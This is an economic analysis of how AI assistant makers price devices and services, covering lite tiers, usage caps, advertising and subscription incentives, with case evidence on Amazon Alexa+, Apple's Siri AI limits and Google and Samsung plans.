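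With 30 keen households and 70 casual ones, the same lite version does harm. If the firm sells only the full assistant, its most profitable price is $8, and every household buys it. Once it adds the lite version, it charges $18 for the full version and $7 for the lite one. The keen households then pay $10 more for the same assistant, and the casual households get a worse one.

Damaging a product to create a lite version is profitable only if the damage lowers the product's value proportionally more for keen buyers than for casual ones. McAfee proves that a firm shouldn't offer a lite version if it costs as much to supply as the full one and every buyer values it at 60% of the full one. The ideal lite version has everything casual users want and nothing extra for keen ones. A smart speaker, for example, might include timers and music for free and charge for long conversations and complicated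 routines.

A free tier is a lite version priced at zero, and it's expensive for the firm if keen households like it. In the example with 50 of each, giving away the lite version would force the price of the full one down to $11. The firm would then need $9 a month in advertising revenue from each free household to earn the original $1,000.

The result that everyone can gain from a lite version applies when the alternative is no affordable version at all. It doesn't justify removing a function from speakers people already own, since they have paid for that function.

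Advertising can play the same role as damage. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly AI platform whose ads make its answers less useful. When the platform offers ad-free plans alongside plans with some ads, the quality of those middle plans falls. Subscribers to the ad-free plan then have a poorer alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. Some people on the plans with the most ads gain, because advertising pays for a service they would not otherwise have. For consumers as a whole, a moderate limit on ads can be better than either a ban or no limit.

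Some recent work suggests that AI firms have little reason to degrade the model itself. Zhong (2025), in *Token Is All You Price*, considers users who differ in how urgently they need an answer. The seller earns the most by giving everyone the same model, designed to serve users as well as possible, and selling different token caps. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, also arrive at menus of token budgets. But a tight cap can push people to upgrade just as a worse model can. When Zhong extends the analysis to allow imperfect answers, the seller's most profitable plans let quality fall once a user reaches the cap.

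### Moving functions off the device

Sharp's customers could undo the damage because the function was inside a machine they owned. A function on the maker's server is much harder to recover, since the server can check every request against a list of paying accounts.

Suppose a speaker's own chip can run a function that would cost 20 cents a month per user on a server. If the firm leaves the function on the chip, unlocked, owners can use it forever without paying. If it moves the function to the server and reserves it for subscribers, it spends 20 cents a month to protect a $10 fee. The firm would do better to leave the computing on the chip but require authorization from the server, which costs almost nothing.

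Arbuzov and colleagues note that Mazda sold cars with built-in remote start in 2020 and made it a subscription feature in 2023. They add that some washing machines, dishwashers and fridges need an internet connection to keep all their functions.

Firms also have good reasons to use a server. The largest AI models don't fit on a speaker, and a firm can improve every speaker at once by updating the shared model. Running a function on a server is therefore weak evidence that the firm plans to charge for it.

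### Changing the terms once people own the device

Once people own a speaker, switching costs let its maker raise the fee, add ads or charge for something that used to be free. The maker can also change the device through software updates.

Arbuzov and colleagues model a monopolist that can shorten a product's life through a software update after selling it. The monopolist always tries to do so, although a public outcry or a regulator may force it to back down. Buyers expect the attempt and pay less from the start, so the firm can earn less profit than if it had been able to commit to not shortening the product's life. Warranties and buyback promises could help it commit, but a firm that can rewrite its own terms may need a regulator to make its promises believable.

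Devices can also slow down without such a strategy. Arbuzov and colleagues cite research that attributes some phone slowdowns to efforts to preserve the battery. They also discuss Shankar's rival model, in which a firm either disables old products completely or leaves them alone, so a gradual slowdown would have a technical cause.

The seller in these models wants to sell replacements. A firm that relies on subscription revenue has less reason to disable a subscriber's device, but it can use the same control over software to start charging for existing functions.

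Reputation is the main check on this, and its strength depends on how many people are still buying. Suppose a firm could collect $5 million by charging existing owners for a function that used to be free, but the bad publicity would cut its sales of new speakers by a third for two years. A firm that sells 500,000 speakers a year at a profit of $10 each would lose about $3.3 million in profit and would introduce the charge, while one that sells two million a year would lose about $13 million and would keep the function free. Owners of a product that is no longer on sale have the least protection, unless the firm expects the bad publicity to hurt sales of its other products.

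An incident in April 2026 shows how reputation can restrain a firm after the sale. Anthropic removed Claude Code, a programming tool, from the Pro plan on its pricing page. According to thefinancialengineer's *The April every AI plan broke*, the company reversed the change within two days, after complaints on the forum Hacker News. Customers could see that change on a web page, but a gradual fall in the quality of answers would be much harder to prove.

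A firm that expects to keep its customers can also offer them better terms at the start. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that build applications on another company's AI model and get better at using it over time. If this experience ties them strongly enough to the model, its developer charges a low fee at first and earns the money back later. A rule requiring full openness can make switching so attractive that the developer gives up on keeping the customer and raises the early fee. By analogy, a rule that let speaker owners take their routines and preferences to a rival might raise the initial price of a service while making it easier to leave. Speaker owners aren't software firms, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

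### Making it hard to leave

The case for subscriptions depends on owners being able to cancel when the service disappoints them, but the firm has a reason to make cancelling difficult. That reason is stronger with AI services, because a subscriber who has stopped using one costs almost nothing to serve. The firm keeps nearly all of that subscriber's $10, compared with $6 from an active user.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 50 of them decide to leave each month. If the firm replaces the cancel button with a phone call, and half of those 50 put off the call for two months, it collects an extra $500 from each month's group.

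Requiring a phone call to cancel may also discourage people from signing up. A typical subscriber uses the service for 20 months and brings in $120 after serving costs, so the firm is worse off if it loses five new subscribers a month because of the phone call. Making cancellation hard is therefore profitable only if few people learn about it before they join. Billing records are needed to measure how many people forget to cancel or put it off.

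### When a firm wants less use and when it wants more

Every answer costs an AI firm money, so how the firm earns income affects how much it wants people to use the service. Suppose each request costs the maker of a speaker 2 cents. Under one plan, households pay a flat $10 a month. Under the other, they pay nothing, but one request in ten is about shopping and earns the firm 30 cents from ads or commissions, an average of 3 cents per request.

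| Requests a month | Monthly profit, flat fee | Monthly profit, ads and shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8 | $1 |
| 200 | $6 | $2 |
| 400 | $2 | $4 |
| 700 | −$4 | $7 |

An update that raised a household's use from 200 to 400 requests a month would cost the firm $4 a month under the flat fee but earn it an extra $2 under advertising. The firm would therefore have a financial reason to withhold the update under the flat fee and to release it under advertising.

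The flat-fee firm earns the most from customers who use the assistant enough to keep paying, but not much more. Most customers who stopped using it altogether would eventually cancel. If households that make 100 requests a month stay for 10 months and those that make 200 stay for 20, each household in the first group is worth $80 to the firm and each in the second is worth $120. A household that makes 400 requests a month would have to stay for five years to be worth $120.

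Very heavy users can cost a provider far more than they pay. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a project that used AI to turn mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Its author spent about $100 over the two weeks on a $200-a-month plan, but a usage tool showed that, at metered prices, more than $650 would have been charged for about two days of use. The provider's own costs were probably lower, since metered prices may include a profit.

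Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, compares subscription plans to insurance, in which light users pay for heavy ones and a cap limits what any one customer can cost. Suppose the cap is $8 of computing a month and a household wants $20 worth. Under a hard cap, service stops once the firm has spent $8. If the firm instead handles the remaining $12 worth with a model that costs a quarter as much, it spends $11 in total. If it provides the full $20 worth and charges for the part above the cap, it no longer has a reason to discourage use.

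Metering charges for every unit of use. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) reports a survey of AI price pages in which metering was the most common approach, used by 41% of them in September 2026. Metering protects the firm from the expense of heavy use but rewards it for increasing the customer's bill. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) notes that AI services can charge for hidden reasoning and for draft answers the user never sees. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that this gives firms an incentive to overcharge.

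A firm that charges by the token can also profit from its choice of default. In the model in *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026), the provider chooses both a price per token and how much reasoning the AI does unless the user changes the setting. The default matters when users value not having to adjust it, which seems likely for someone asking a speaker about the weather. Users who don't mind adjusting it will choose the amount of reasoning that suits them, whatever the default.

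OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ads in ChatGPT were already bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, as Ji and colleagues note. When OpenAI introduced the ads, free users could avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day, which fits the idea that ads pay for free users' use of the service.

Too many ads can drive people away, however. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that intrusive ads make people engage less with AI services. A firm that also sells subscriptions may hold back ads when someone is close to subscribing. In the model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), an ad-free answer can persuade that person to subscribe, and the firm gains more from withholding ads when the subscription price is higher.

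Many firms collect both fees and advertising money, so they care about what people use the service for as well as how much they use it. In the example, once a household has paid its $10, a question about history costs the firm 2 cents and a question about cameras earns it 28 cents. The firm would earn more by steering conversations toward shopping, even if the number of conversations stayed the same.

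Cheaper computing would weaken the flat-fee firm's reason to discourage use. If a request cost 0.2 cents, the household that makes 700 requests a month would yield a profit of $8.60 instead of a $4 loss. Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce a platform's interest in advertising, however. In Ji and colleagues' model, it leads the platform to show fewer ads, but total ad revenue can still rise because better answers make the remaining ads more valuable.

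### Predictions

These models identify incentives but not how strongly real firms respond to them. If the incentives matter in practice, data on devices, prices and subscribers should show the following:

- Makers support devices for longer when many owners subscribe. If support lasts no longer than for similar devices without a fee, the main argument in favor of subscriptions is weak.
- Free tiers lose the functions that heavy users value and keep the ones casual users want. Equal cuts to everything would suggest that the firm is just saving money.
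- Firms charge for functions that the device could run by itself. If they charge only for functions that are expensive to run on a server, costs are the better explanation.
- Terms get worse more often after sales of new devices slow down. If they worsen just as often while sales are growing, reputation is a weaker check than the models suggest.
- When a firm makes it easier to cancel, most of the additional cancellations come from people who had stopped using the service.
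- Firms that rely on flat fees tighten their caps when heavy use grows and relax them when computing gets cheaper. Firms that rely on ads or shopping prompt owners to use the assistant more, especially for purchases. If firms with both kinds of income behave alike, the source of the money matters less than these models imply.

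## What company accounts and internal documents show

Amazon lost more than $25 billion on its devices business between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2024. Kanebridge News reprinted the report as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households*. Investors could not have worked out this loss from Amazon's published results. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating profit of $8.7 billion in North America, $1.6 billion in other countries and $17.8 billion from cloud computing. It gave no separate figure for devices. The average loss in those five years, about $1.25 billion a quarter, would not be noticeable in totals of that size.

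### Why Amazon lost money on devices

Amazon's devices business, which sells Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells as well as Echo speakers, lost more than $5 billion in 2018 and more than $6 billion in 2019. Some of that money went on staff and product development, which could produce losses of billions even if no speaker were sold below cost. The business employed more than 15,000 people at its peak. If each cost Amazon $200,000 a year, which is only an assumption, the payroll came to $3 billion a year. Amazon also spent over $1 billion developing a household robot called Astro.

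Amazon generally priced Echo speakers and other devices at or below what they cost to make, and sometimes gave speakers away in promotions, according to the report in Kanebridge News. Amazon was open about this razor-and-blades pricing. Dave Limp, then the head of devices, told the Journal in 2019, "We don't have to make money when we sell you the device." He said Amazon made its money when people used the device.

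A former devices executive said that new products didn't need a target date for turning a profit. The aim was to get them into homes first and work out how to make money from them later. Google's speakers were also very cheap, and a former member of the Echo team remembered checking Google's prices constantly. Amazon's low prices therefore fit two of the explanations set out earlier, later income and the defense of a market position. The two are hard to separate, because a firm that expects to earn a lot from each home will compete harder to get into it. In Borenstein and colleagues' model, makers give up their future service profits in this kind of competition, but at Amazon most of those profits never arrived.

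### Counting money earned elsewhere

Amazon's managers tolerated these losses partly because of an internal metric called *downstream impact*, which a team of economists, including a later Nobel Prize winner, developed in 2011. It values a product by what customers spend at Amazon after buying it. This makes sense for the Kindle because people who buy an e-reader usually buy ebooks for it, and Amazon records those sales in its books business. Without some credit for them, the Kindle team's results would understate its contribution.

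The Echo team claimed credit for a share of Prime memberships, Amazon Music subscriptions and shopping, which were much more loosely linked to the device. Someone who buys an Echo and joins Prime a month later may have been planning to join anyway for the deliveries. The economists gave a range of estimates, and people familiar with the business told the Journal that the devices team used the top of it when pitching to senior managers. If Amazon lost $10 on the sale of a speaker and the estimate of later income ran from $5 to $25, it would make $15 per speaker at the top of the range but lose $5 at the bottom.

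Teams could also count the same money twice. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could claim part of the membership fee. If each claimed a hypothetical 60% of a $139 fee, their claims would total about $167. Several teams could look healthy by this measure while the business as a whole lost billions. A former Echo employee called the metric "the golden thing that kept us all afloat".

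Managers used the metric to win money and staff, so it is good evidence of motive. It strongly supports the view that Amazon sold Echo speakers to earn income later, and it counts against the view that the assistant was meant to make the hardware profitable. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because most of the income the Echo team claimed credit for came from shopping, music and memberships, which Amazon also sold to people who had no speaker.

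### Timers and doorbells

Echo owners mostly checked the weather and set alarms. A former senior employee told the Journal there was concern inside Amazon that it had hired 10,000 people to make "a smart timer". Former members of Alexa's shopping team said that voice orders brought in little revenue. Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but it wouldn't say how much they bought or how often. An owner who shopped once counts the same in that figure as one who shops every week. Amazon also tried advertising on the speakers, found that the ads bothered people, and cut back.

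Ring, the doorbell camera maker Amazon bought in 2018, did much better. More than half of its doorbell buyers also buy a security subscription, and Kanebridge News lists Ring among Amazon's profitable devices. The hypothetical speaker from the earlier examples breaks even if 12% of buyers subscribe. If 50% subscribed, it would earn its maker $89 over three years.

The gap probably reflects what owners got for free. Echo owners could set timers and hear the forecast without paying, and few wanted more. People buy a doorbell camera largely to find out what happened while they were away, so stored video is close to being the reason to own one. An attach rate for Ring plans includes both subscribers who think the plan is good value and those who pay because the camera is of little use without it, and only the second group has a complaint about autonomy.

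### Amazon starts to charge for Alexa

Andy Jassy became Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and soon reviewed the profitability of its businesses. People familiar with the discussions said he often asked leaders to show how they would make a profit without relying on downstream impact. Amazon Glow, a video-calling device, lost money on each sale and didn't recover the loss from use or content fees. Amazon discontinued Glow in October 2022, a year after its launch, and the Halo fitness band in 2023.

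Jassy also urged the Alexa team to find ways to earn money from the assistant. A group under Heather Zorn, a vice president, began work on a paid version, code-named Banyan. Some of its members doubted that people wanted another subscription. One said the technology wasn't ready but the group had a deadline.

If these accounts are right, Amazon first wanted a fee, and Zorn's group then had to come up with something worth paying for. That favors recurring revenue over the need to pay for servers as the explanation. But the accounts come from unnamed people, and an assistant built on generative AI was going to be expensive to run whatever the reason for building it. An Amazon spokeswoman told the Journal that the opportunity was greater than a balance sheet would suggest.

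Subscription fees alone were unlikely to cover Alexa's losses. *Amazon's money-bleeding Alexa division could face more cuts* (Daniel, 2024) reports a Bank of America estimate from when Amazon was planning to charge $5 to $10 a month. The analysts assumed that 10% of 100 million active users would pay, which gives $600 million a year at the lower price and $1.2 billion at the higher one. The Alexa division had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2022. To cover that at $10 a month, about 42% of active users would have had to subscribe, even if the new assistant cost nothing to run. That is close to the subscription rate among doorbell owners, but Alexa users were used to getting features such as timers for free.

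Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in March 2025. Including it in Prime revived the earlier measurement problem, because the assistant's value to Amazon again depends on an estimate of what it adds to memberships, shopping and advertising. Jassy's 2026 figure on Alexa+ users who join Prime is effectively a claim about downstream impact, though it is not labelled as one. An Amazon spokeswoman had said in 2024 that the company would continue to judge its businesses partly by how they help its other businesses grow.

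### Amazon's hardware gets more expensive

Amazon has been raising the prices of its devices. Panos Panay, who took over the devices division in 2023, said in a 2025 Bloomberg interview reprinted by Advisor Perspectives that the division still lost money overall, but some product lines were profitable and others were heading that way. He disputed that the hardware was a loss leader, a product sold cheaply to bring in other business, and wanted premium models with higher margins.

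That year's Echo Show 8 cost $80 more than the previous model, and the new color Kindle Scribe was Amazon's most expensive e-reader by about $200. In October 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) presented a line of aluminum tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229. The newest Echo Dot costs $99.99, more than its predecessor, and the Echo Studio speaker costs $219.99, or $249.99 with a camera.

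The main exception in 2025 was a $40 Fire TV stick, which Panay spoke of most proudly because so many people could afford it. Amazon also shows advertising on Fire TV, and the Fire TV team takes credit for some of the revenue. The exception fits the theory fairly well, because a low price makes most sense for a device that earns money from people who never subscribe.

Alexa+ also runs on Amazon devices that are more than five years old. This fits the subscription models, in which a firm that expects monthly income from owners has a reason to keep old devices useful. But Amazon has other reasons too, since it can sell Prime or show ads through each old speaker that runs the new assistant.

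### Apple profits on both sides

Apple makes a large profit on its devices before it sells any services. *Gross margin* is a company's sales minus the direct cost of what it sold, before research, marketing and tax. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) reports a gross margin of $108.8 billion on products sales of $272.6 billion, or 39.9%, for the nine months to June 27, 2026. For services, the margin was $70.0 billion on sales of $91.7 billion, or 76.3%. Who Reports Today's *How Does Apple (AAPL) Make Money?* (2026) gives the sales and costs for the September quarter, the last of the financial year.

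| | Sales ($bn) | Gross margin ($bn) | Margin as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, nine months to June | 272.6 | 108.8 | 39.9% |
| Services, nine months to June | 91.7 | 70.0 | 76.3% |
| Products, September quarter | 82.9 | 30.8 | 37.2% |
| Services, September quarter | 31.6 | 24.0 | 76.0% |
| Products, full year | 355.5 | 139.7 | 39.3% |
| Services, full year | 123.3 | 93.9 | 76.2% |

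Refunds of US tariffs slightly raised Apple's margin on products. They added about 2 percentage points to the company's overall gross margin in the June quarter, as Apple (2026) reported at the time, and about 1 point in the September quarter, according to the annual results from Apple (2026). The refunds came to roughly $3.3 billion across the two quarters, and without them the full-year margin on products would be about 38%.

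Products supplied about 60% of Apple's gross profit for the year, which would be impossible if it sold its devices at or below cost. Apple as a whole therefore does not fit razor-and-blades pricing. In the first nine months, product sales grew 17% and services sales grew 14%. Apple is more like Gillette in its patent years, when it charged a high price for the razor and also had a good business in blades. However, the filing reports all products together, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple sells a particular speaker at cost.

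Services are still worth a great deal to Apple because so many of its devices are in use. *苹果财报会实录* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese finance site's translated record of Apple's November call with analysts, puts the number at more than 2.5 billion. Services sales for the year come to about $49 per device, of which about $38 is gross profit. That average includes advertising, payments and cloud storage, so it doesn't measure what AI earns. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) reports more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions, but one owner may have several, so the figure can't be used as an attach rate.

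On the November call, Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, and its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, both highlighted iCloud+. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, describes it as a former file storage plan that is becoming a general membership. In 100 countries it now includes Apple TV and Apple Arcade, and subscribers get more daily use of the AI features that run on Apple's servers. Snell concludes that Apple sees iCloud+ as a new source of growth in services, and suspects that the analysts were happy to hear of a plan to make money from AI.

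Apple has reason to want more revenue from services, because growth in services sales slowed to almost 10% in the September quarter, the lowest rate in three years. The company expects 8% to 9% in the next quarter, below the 10.7% that analysts had expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*. This is decent evidence that Apple wants recurring revenue from AI, but poor evidence that it built the AI for that purpose, since a company that only wanted to cover its server costs would also give paying customers a higher limit. Snell suggests that Apple had a hardware motive for its new smart display, HomeView, because sales in the category that includes home devices fell 8% and Apple needed something new to sell.

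### What Meta and Google disclose

In its annual report for 2024, Meta reported an operating loss of $17.7 billion on sales of $2.1 billion for Reality Labs, the division that makes its smart glasses and virtual-reality headsets. Selling hardware below cost can't explain most of that loss. Even if every device had cost twice its price to make, the shortfall would have been about $2.1 billion, or an eighth of the loss. The rest would have to be research and other overheads. Meta may hope to recover the money from later devices, fees or advertising, but today's loss would be the same under any of these plans.

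Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed less. Its report for the same year combined sales of Pixel phones and other devices with revenue from its app store and subscriptions such as YouTube Premium. It gave profit only for a much larger segment that also includes search advertising, so outsiders can't tell whether Google makes or loses money on a phone or a speaker. The best evidence about its speaker prices comes from Amazon, where staff worried about them and asked one another whether they were competing with Google to set the lowest price.

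### Memory prices and cheap devices

Memory chips became much more expensive in 2026. Snell points out that Apple keeps less of each dollar of sales even though it has raised prices across its range. Its gross margin fell from 50.1% in the June quarter to 47.9% in the September quarter, and Apple expects 45% to 46% in the December quarter. Evans attributes that forecast to memory prices and the cost of rolling out Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. Ternus expects memory prices to keep rising after that quarter.

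A maker of cheap speakers is much less able to absorb higher memory costs. If memory adds $10 to the cost of every device, the margin on a $1,000 phone that used to cost $600 to make falls from 40% to 39%. The loss on the invented $50 speaker doubles from $10 to $20, which raises its break-even attach rate from 12% to about 16%. Charging $60 would bring that rate back to 12%. The maker could also put less memory in the speaker and do more of the work on servers, but each free user would then cost more to serve.

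Expensive memory therefore makes it harder to sell a device at a loss, and gives a firm that still does so a stronger reason to collect money afterward. It could also explain the Echo Dot's $99.99 price, but probably not all of Amazon's move to higher prices, because Panay was already calling better margins a goal in 2025.

### How accounting choices change the margins

Siri AI comes with Apple's devices at no separate charge. Parekh said on the November call, in remarks quoted by Snell, that Apple will defer part of the device's price and record it as revenue gradually over the device's life, as it already does for Maps, the older Siri and iCloud. It will count the server costs as a cost of services. Apple includes such deferred revenue in its services sales, so some of its "services revenue" comes from people who bought a phone but never signed up for a service.

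Apple doesn't sell Siri AI on its own, so it has to estimate how much of a device's price belongs to the service. Suppose a phone sells for $1,000, costs $600 to make and uses $15 worth of server time over its life.

| Part of the price counted as services | Margin on the phone | Margin on services |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| $60 | 36.2% | 75.0% |

In both cases the buyer pays $1,000 and Apple keeps $385. The services look far more lucrative in the second case only because the labels have changed.

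Research spending makes a bigger difference. Apple spent about $45.8 billion on research and development in the financial year, 32% more than the year before, and in its June filing it attributed the growth partly to investment in AI. The gross margins for products and services exclude this spending. If Apple charged all of it to services, the services margin would drop from 76% to 39%, about the same as the products margin. That would assign too much to services, since Apple also designs phones and chips, but Apple doesn't publish the actual share.

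None of these four companies reports what it earns from AI per device. Even if Apple did, the figure would not show whether it built Siri AI to sell subscriptions, to sell phones or to keep owners from using a rival's assistant. Amazon's motives are clearer because reporters learned how its managers argued for funding within the company. But the internal documents cover losses only through 2021, before anyone could subscribe to Alexa+.

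## What the terms of current products show

Starting with the 27.3 software release, due in December 2026, how much iPhone owners can use Siri AI will depend partly on how much cloud storage they pay for. Siri AI stays free on supported devices up to a daily limit, but a higher limit will require one of the larger iCloud+ plans, at $2.99 to $59.99 a month. Apple's accounts don't separate this income from its other services income, though the offer is public and readers can compare it with what other firms charge.

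### How much of Siri AI is free

In June 2026, Apple said that some features running on its servers would have daily caps and that most iCloud+ plans would include more use. In September it added Siri AI by name to the list of capped features and confirmed that expanded access would cost money, as iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported. Apple had not yet given the fee or the size of the limits, so someone who bought an iPhone that month could not know how soon they would reach a limit or what further use would cost.

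*Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reproduced Apple's revised terms in November. The terms limit the use of Siri AI, image generation, some photo edits, the cloud models in Shortcuts (Apple's app for automating tasks), and other companies' apps that use Apple's models on its servers. Apple promises a "generous daily usage limit" for Siri AI. An owner who reaches it has to wait for the reset before making more "advanced requests", but can still set timers and create calendar events. AI that runs on the device stays free, according to TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits*.

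Apple still hasn't said how large the free allowance is. It describes the paid allowances as multiples of a "standard device limit" that it doesn't state, and those multiples are maximums. The limits can also vary with the complexity of a request and demand on Apple's servers.

The only figures for Siri AI's usage limits come from a leaker called pdfu, who found them in the code of a test version. According to *Start Counting Your Siri Requests Before iOS 27.3 Arrives* (Balac, 2026), each iPhone gets 20 tokens a day for Siri AI. A token is one trip to Apple's servers, not a fragment of a word. Finding a bookshop that is open now takes two trips, so 20 tokens would cover about ten such questions. Apple hasn't confirmed the number and could change it before release. The limit may not apply everywhere, since devices in the UK and some other places reportedly use a general pool instead of a separate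 allowance for each feature.

| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Siri AI allowance | Daily tokens, if the leak is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Standard | 20 |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard | 20 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | 40 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | 100 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | 200 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | 400 |

Cult of Mac's *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (2026) puts the current free limit at 320 requests a day. If the paid plans' limits are counted the same way, most of those plans won't make up for the cut, and an owner would have to pay $59.99 a month to get more requests than are now free.

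Server costs alone can't easily explain a cut of that size, because answering a request is unlikely to have become sixteen times more expensive since September. But Apple may have set a loose limit at first to see how people used the assistant, intending to tighten it later.

Balac notes that Mahmoud Itani, a writer at Macworld, hit the cap on the 2 TB plan after a handful of fairly light tasks. According to the leaked numbers, that plan allows 100 trips to the servers. Either ordinary tasks need many more trips than the bookshop question, or the limit he hit was not the leaked one. Owners can't check which explanation is right, so they can't work out before subscribing how many more questions the money will buy.

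### What a larger allowance costs

The plans charge fairly similar prices for each extra standard allowance, whatever its size. The 200 GB plan adds one for $2.99. The 2 TB plan adds four for $9.99, or about $2.50 each, and the two largest plans charge $3.33 and $3.16 per allowance. One would expect a firm covering its server costs to charge fees that rise with use.

But Apple was charging these prices for storage years before Siri AI existed. It seems to have fitted the allowances to the old prices rather than basing prices on the AI's cost. People who already pay $9.99 to store their photos will get five times the standard allowance at no extra charge. Someone with few photos who wants the same allowance has to buy two terabytes of storage, because Apple doesn't sell the allowance separately. Once they have filled some of that storage, leaving the plan also means moving their files.

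Each device has its own limit, so someone who owns an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three allowances. This rewards people for buying more Apple hardware, and it is the only part of the offer that fits the hardware explanation better than the subscription explanation.

Some features have no free allowance. The most capable cloud model in Shortcuts requires at least the 200 GB plan. In the Home app, Apple includes AI features such as video summaries for one camera in the 2 TB plan, two cameras in the 6 TB plan and five in the 12 TB plan. A household that wants summaries from its front and back doors therefore pays $29.99 a month, $20 more than for the front door alone. Serving the second camera probably costs Apple much less than $20 a month, though the household also gets 4 TB more storage.

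Apple's usage terms allow it to change the limits at any time and to remove any AI feature without notice or liability. Apple treats continued use as agreement to any changes. Economic models suggest that buyers should pay less for a device whose maker keeps this much freedom, but buyers would have to read the terms to know about it.

The iPhone does not depend on Siri AI. iClarified reported that Apple did not launch the service in China and at first left it off iPhones in the European Union. People there bought the same phones and used them without it.

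### Alexa+ costs more on its own than with Prime

Amazon, by contrast, gives unlimited use to the whole household of anyone who has Prime or pays for Alexa+ alone. It caps only the free text chat on its website and in the phone app. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* reports that Amazon, like Apple, wouldn't say how much free use it allows.

The fee for Alexa+ alone has little to do with the cost of running it. In the US it is higher than the price of Prime, which includes the assistant, and the gap may be much wider in Japan. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reports that Amazon launched a free early version there on October 29 and will later charge 3,000 yen a month, though Prime members will also get it free. Amazon set the Japanese price of Prime at 600 yen a month in 2023. If that price hasn't changed, Alexa+ alone will cost five times as much as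 the membership that includes it.

Alexa+ costs 3,000 yen separately but is included in a 600-yen Prime membership, so Amazon can't need 3,000 yen from each user to pay for servers. If most members hardly use Alexa+ while people who buy it separately use it heavily, that could explain some of the difference, but the separate fee probably also serves to steer people toward Prime.

So far Amazon has not charged US Prime members extra for Alexa+. DealNews (2026) notes that the annual price of Prime had stayed at $139 since 2022, and it was the same this autumn, months after Alexa+ was added. If Amazon later raises the price and cites the assistant as a reason, members who never use it will be unable to switch to a cheaper Prime without it unless Amazon creates one.

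Amazon also gave the assistant away before charging for it. Tens of millions of people joined the US early access program, which ended in February 2026 when the current fees began. In July Amazon was still offering free early access in Brazil, Mexico and several European countries. Households that have used the assistant free for a year will find it harder to switch when the fee begins. But early access is also a common way to test unfinished software, and Echo owners who decline to pay can still use the original Alexa.

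Paying for Alexa+ doesn't cover everything that connects to it. Ring camera features need an additional subscription, even for Prime members. The assistant is otherwise free on Fire TV, but TechRepublic lists the advanced Home Modes among the functions reserved for people with Prime or the paid plan.

A company can later make a paid service free for device owners. The May 2026 version of Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* ruled out free use of Alexa+ on both Echo and Fire TV devices. Three months later, Amazon made it free on Fire TV. Amazon still charges for it on Echo devices, perhaps because a television, unlike a speaker, gives the company a large screen for advertising.

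### Google and Samsung's promises

Google Home Premium costs $10 or $20 a month. It lets people talk more conversationally with Gemini, Google's AI model, through the company's speakers, and gives its cameras longer video histories. The $20 plan adds AI descriptions of what the cameras have recorded. Google has said the features people already had for free will stay free. That protects an owner who wants a speaker for timers and music. It doesn't cover anything Google adds later, so the free version could stay as good as it was and still fall further behind the paid one each year.

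Google also includes Home Premium in its wider AI plans. When it launched the service in October 2025, the $19.99 Google AI Pro plan included the $10 home plan, cloud storage and greater use of Gemini on phones and computers. A household considering the $20 home plan could get AI Pro for the same price, though with only the $10 home plan included. As with Prime, the price of the separate product makes the bundle look like the better buy.

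When Google unbundled its home service in the UK, some customers' bills went up, even though separate sale is what critics of bundling usually ask for. If a firm removes a home service from a £19 AI plan and sells it separately for £8 without lowering the plan's price, a household that wants both pays £27, and one that wants only the AI plan saves nothing. Separate sale gives people more control over what they buy, but it saves them money only if the price of the remaining plan also falls.

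When Samsung introduced Galaxy AI, its set of AI features for phones and tablets, in January 2024, it guaranteed in a footnote that they would be free only until the end of 2025. People who bought a phone for these features might keep it for four or five years, but they were guaranteed less than two years of free use. Samsung later dropped the deadline and said that the basic features it provides are free, but it left room for charges on enhanced ones, and it decides which features count as basic.

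Galaxy phones have a setting that restricts AI processing to the device, and features that run there cost Samsung nothing per request. Balac reports that Samsung is testing a private cloud for Galaxy AI. If more features move to that cloud, free users will become a continuing expense, and Samsung will have the same reason as Apple to limit what they can use for free.

Phones can also come with a trial of a paid AI plan. Buyers of Google's Pixel 10 Pro in 2025 got a year of Google AI Pro, worth about $240 at its monthly price, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 came with six months of a similar Google plan. Like the photo frame subscription described earlier, these plans are bundled with the device at first and come up for renewal later. An owner who doesn't renew loses only the paid features and can keep using the phone. The Samsung offer also helps Google find subscribers among people who didn't buy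 a Google device.

### A wristband and a car

Bee's wristband depends on its service much more than a phone does. It records what its wearer says and hears during the day, and AI turns the conversations into summaries and reminders. The band has no screen or speaker, so it has little use without the service. When Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, the band cost $49.99 and the subscription $19 a month. At those prices, a year's subscription costs more than four times as much as the band.

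Bee's buyers are unlikely to feel that the service has been forced on them, because they bought the device for its summaries. That complaint applies better to devices that people have another reason to own.

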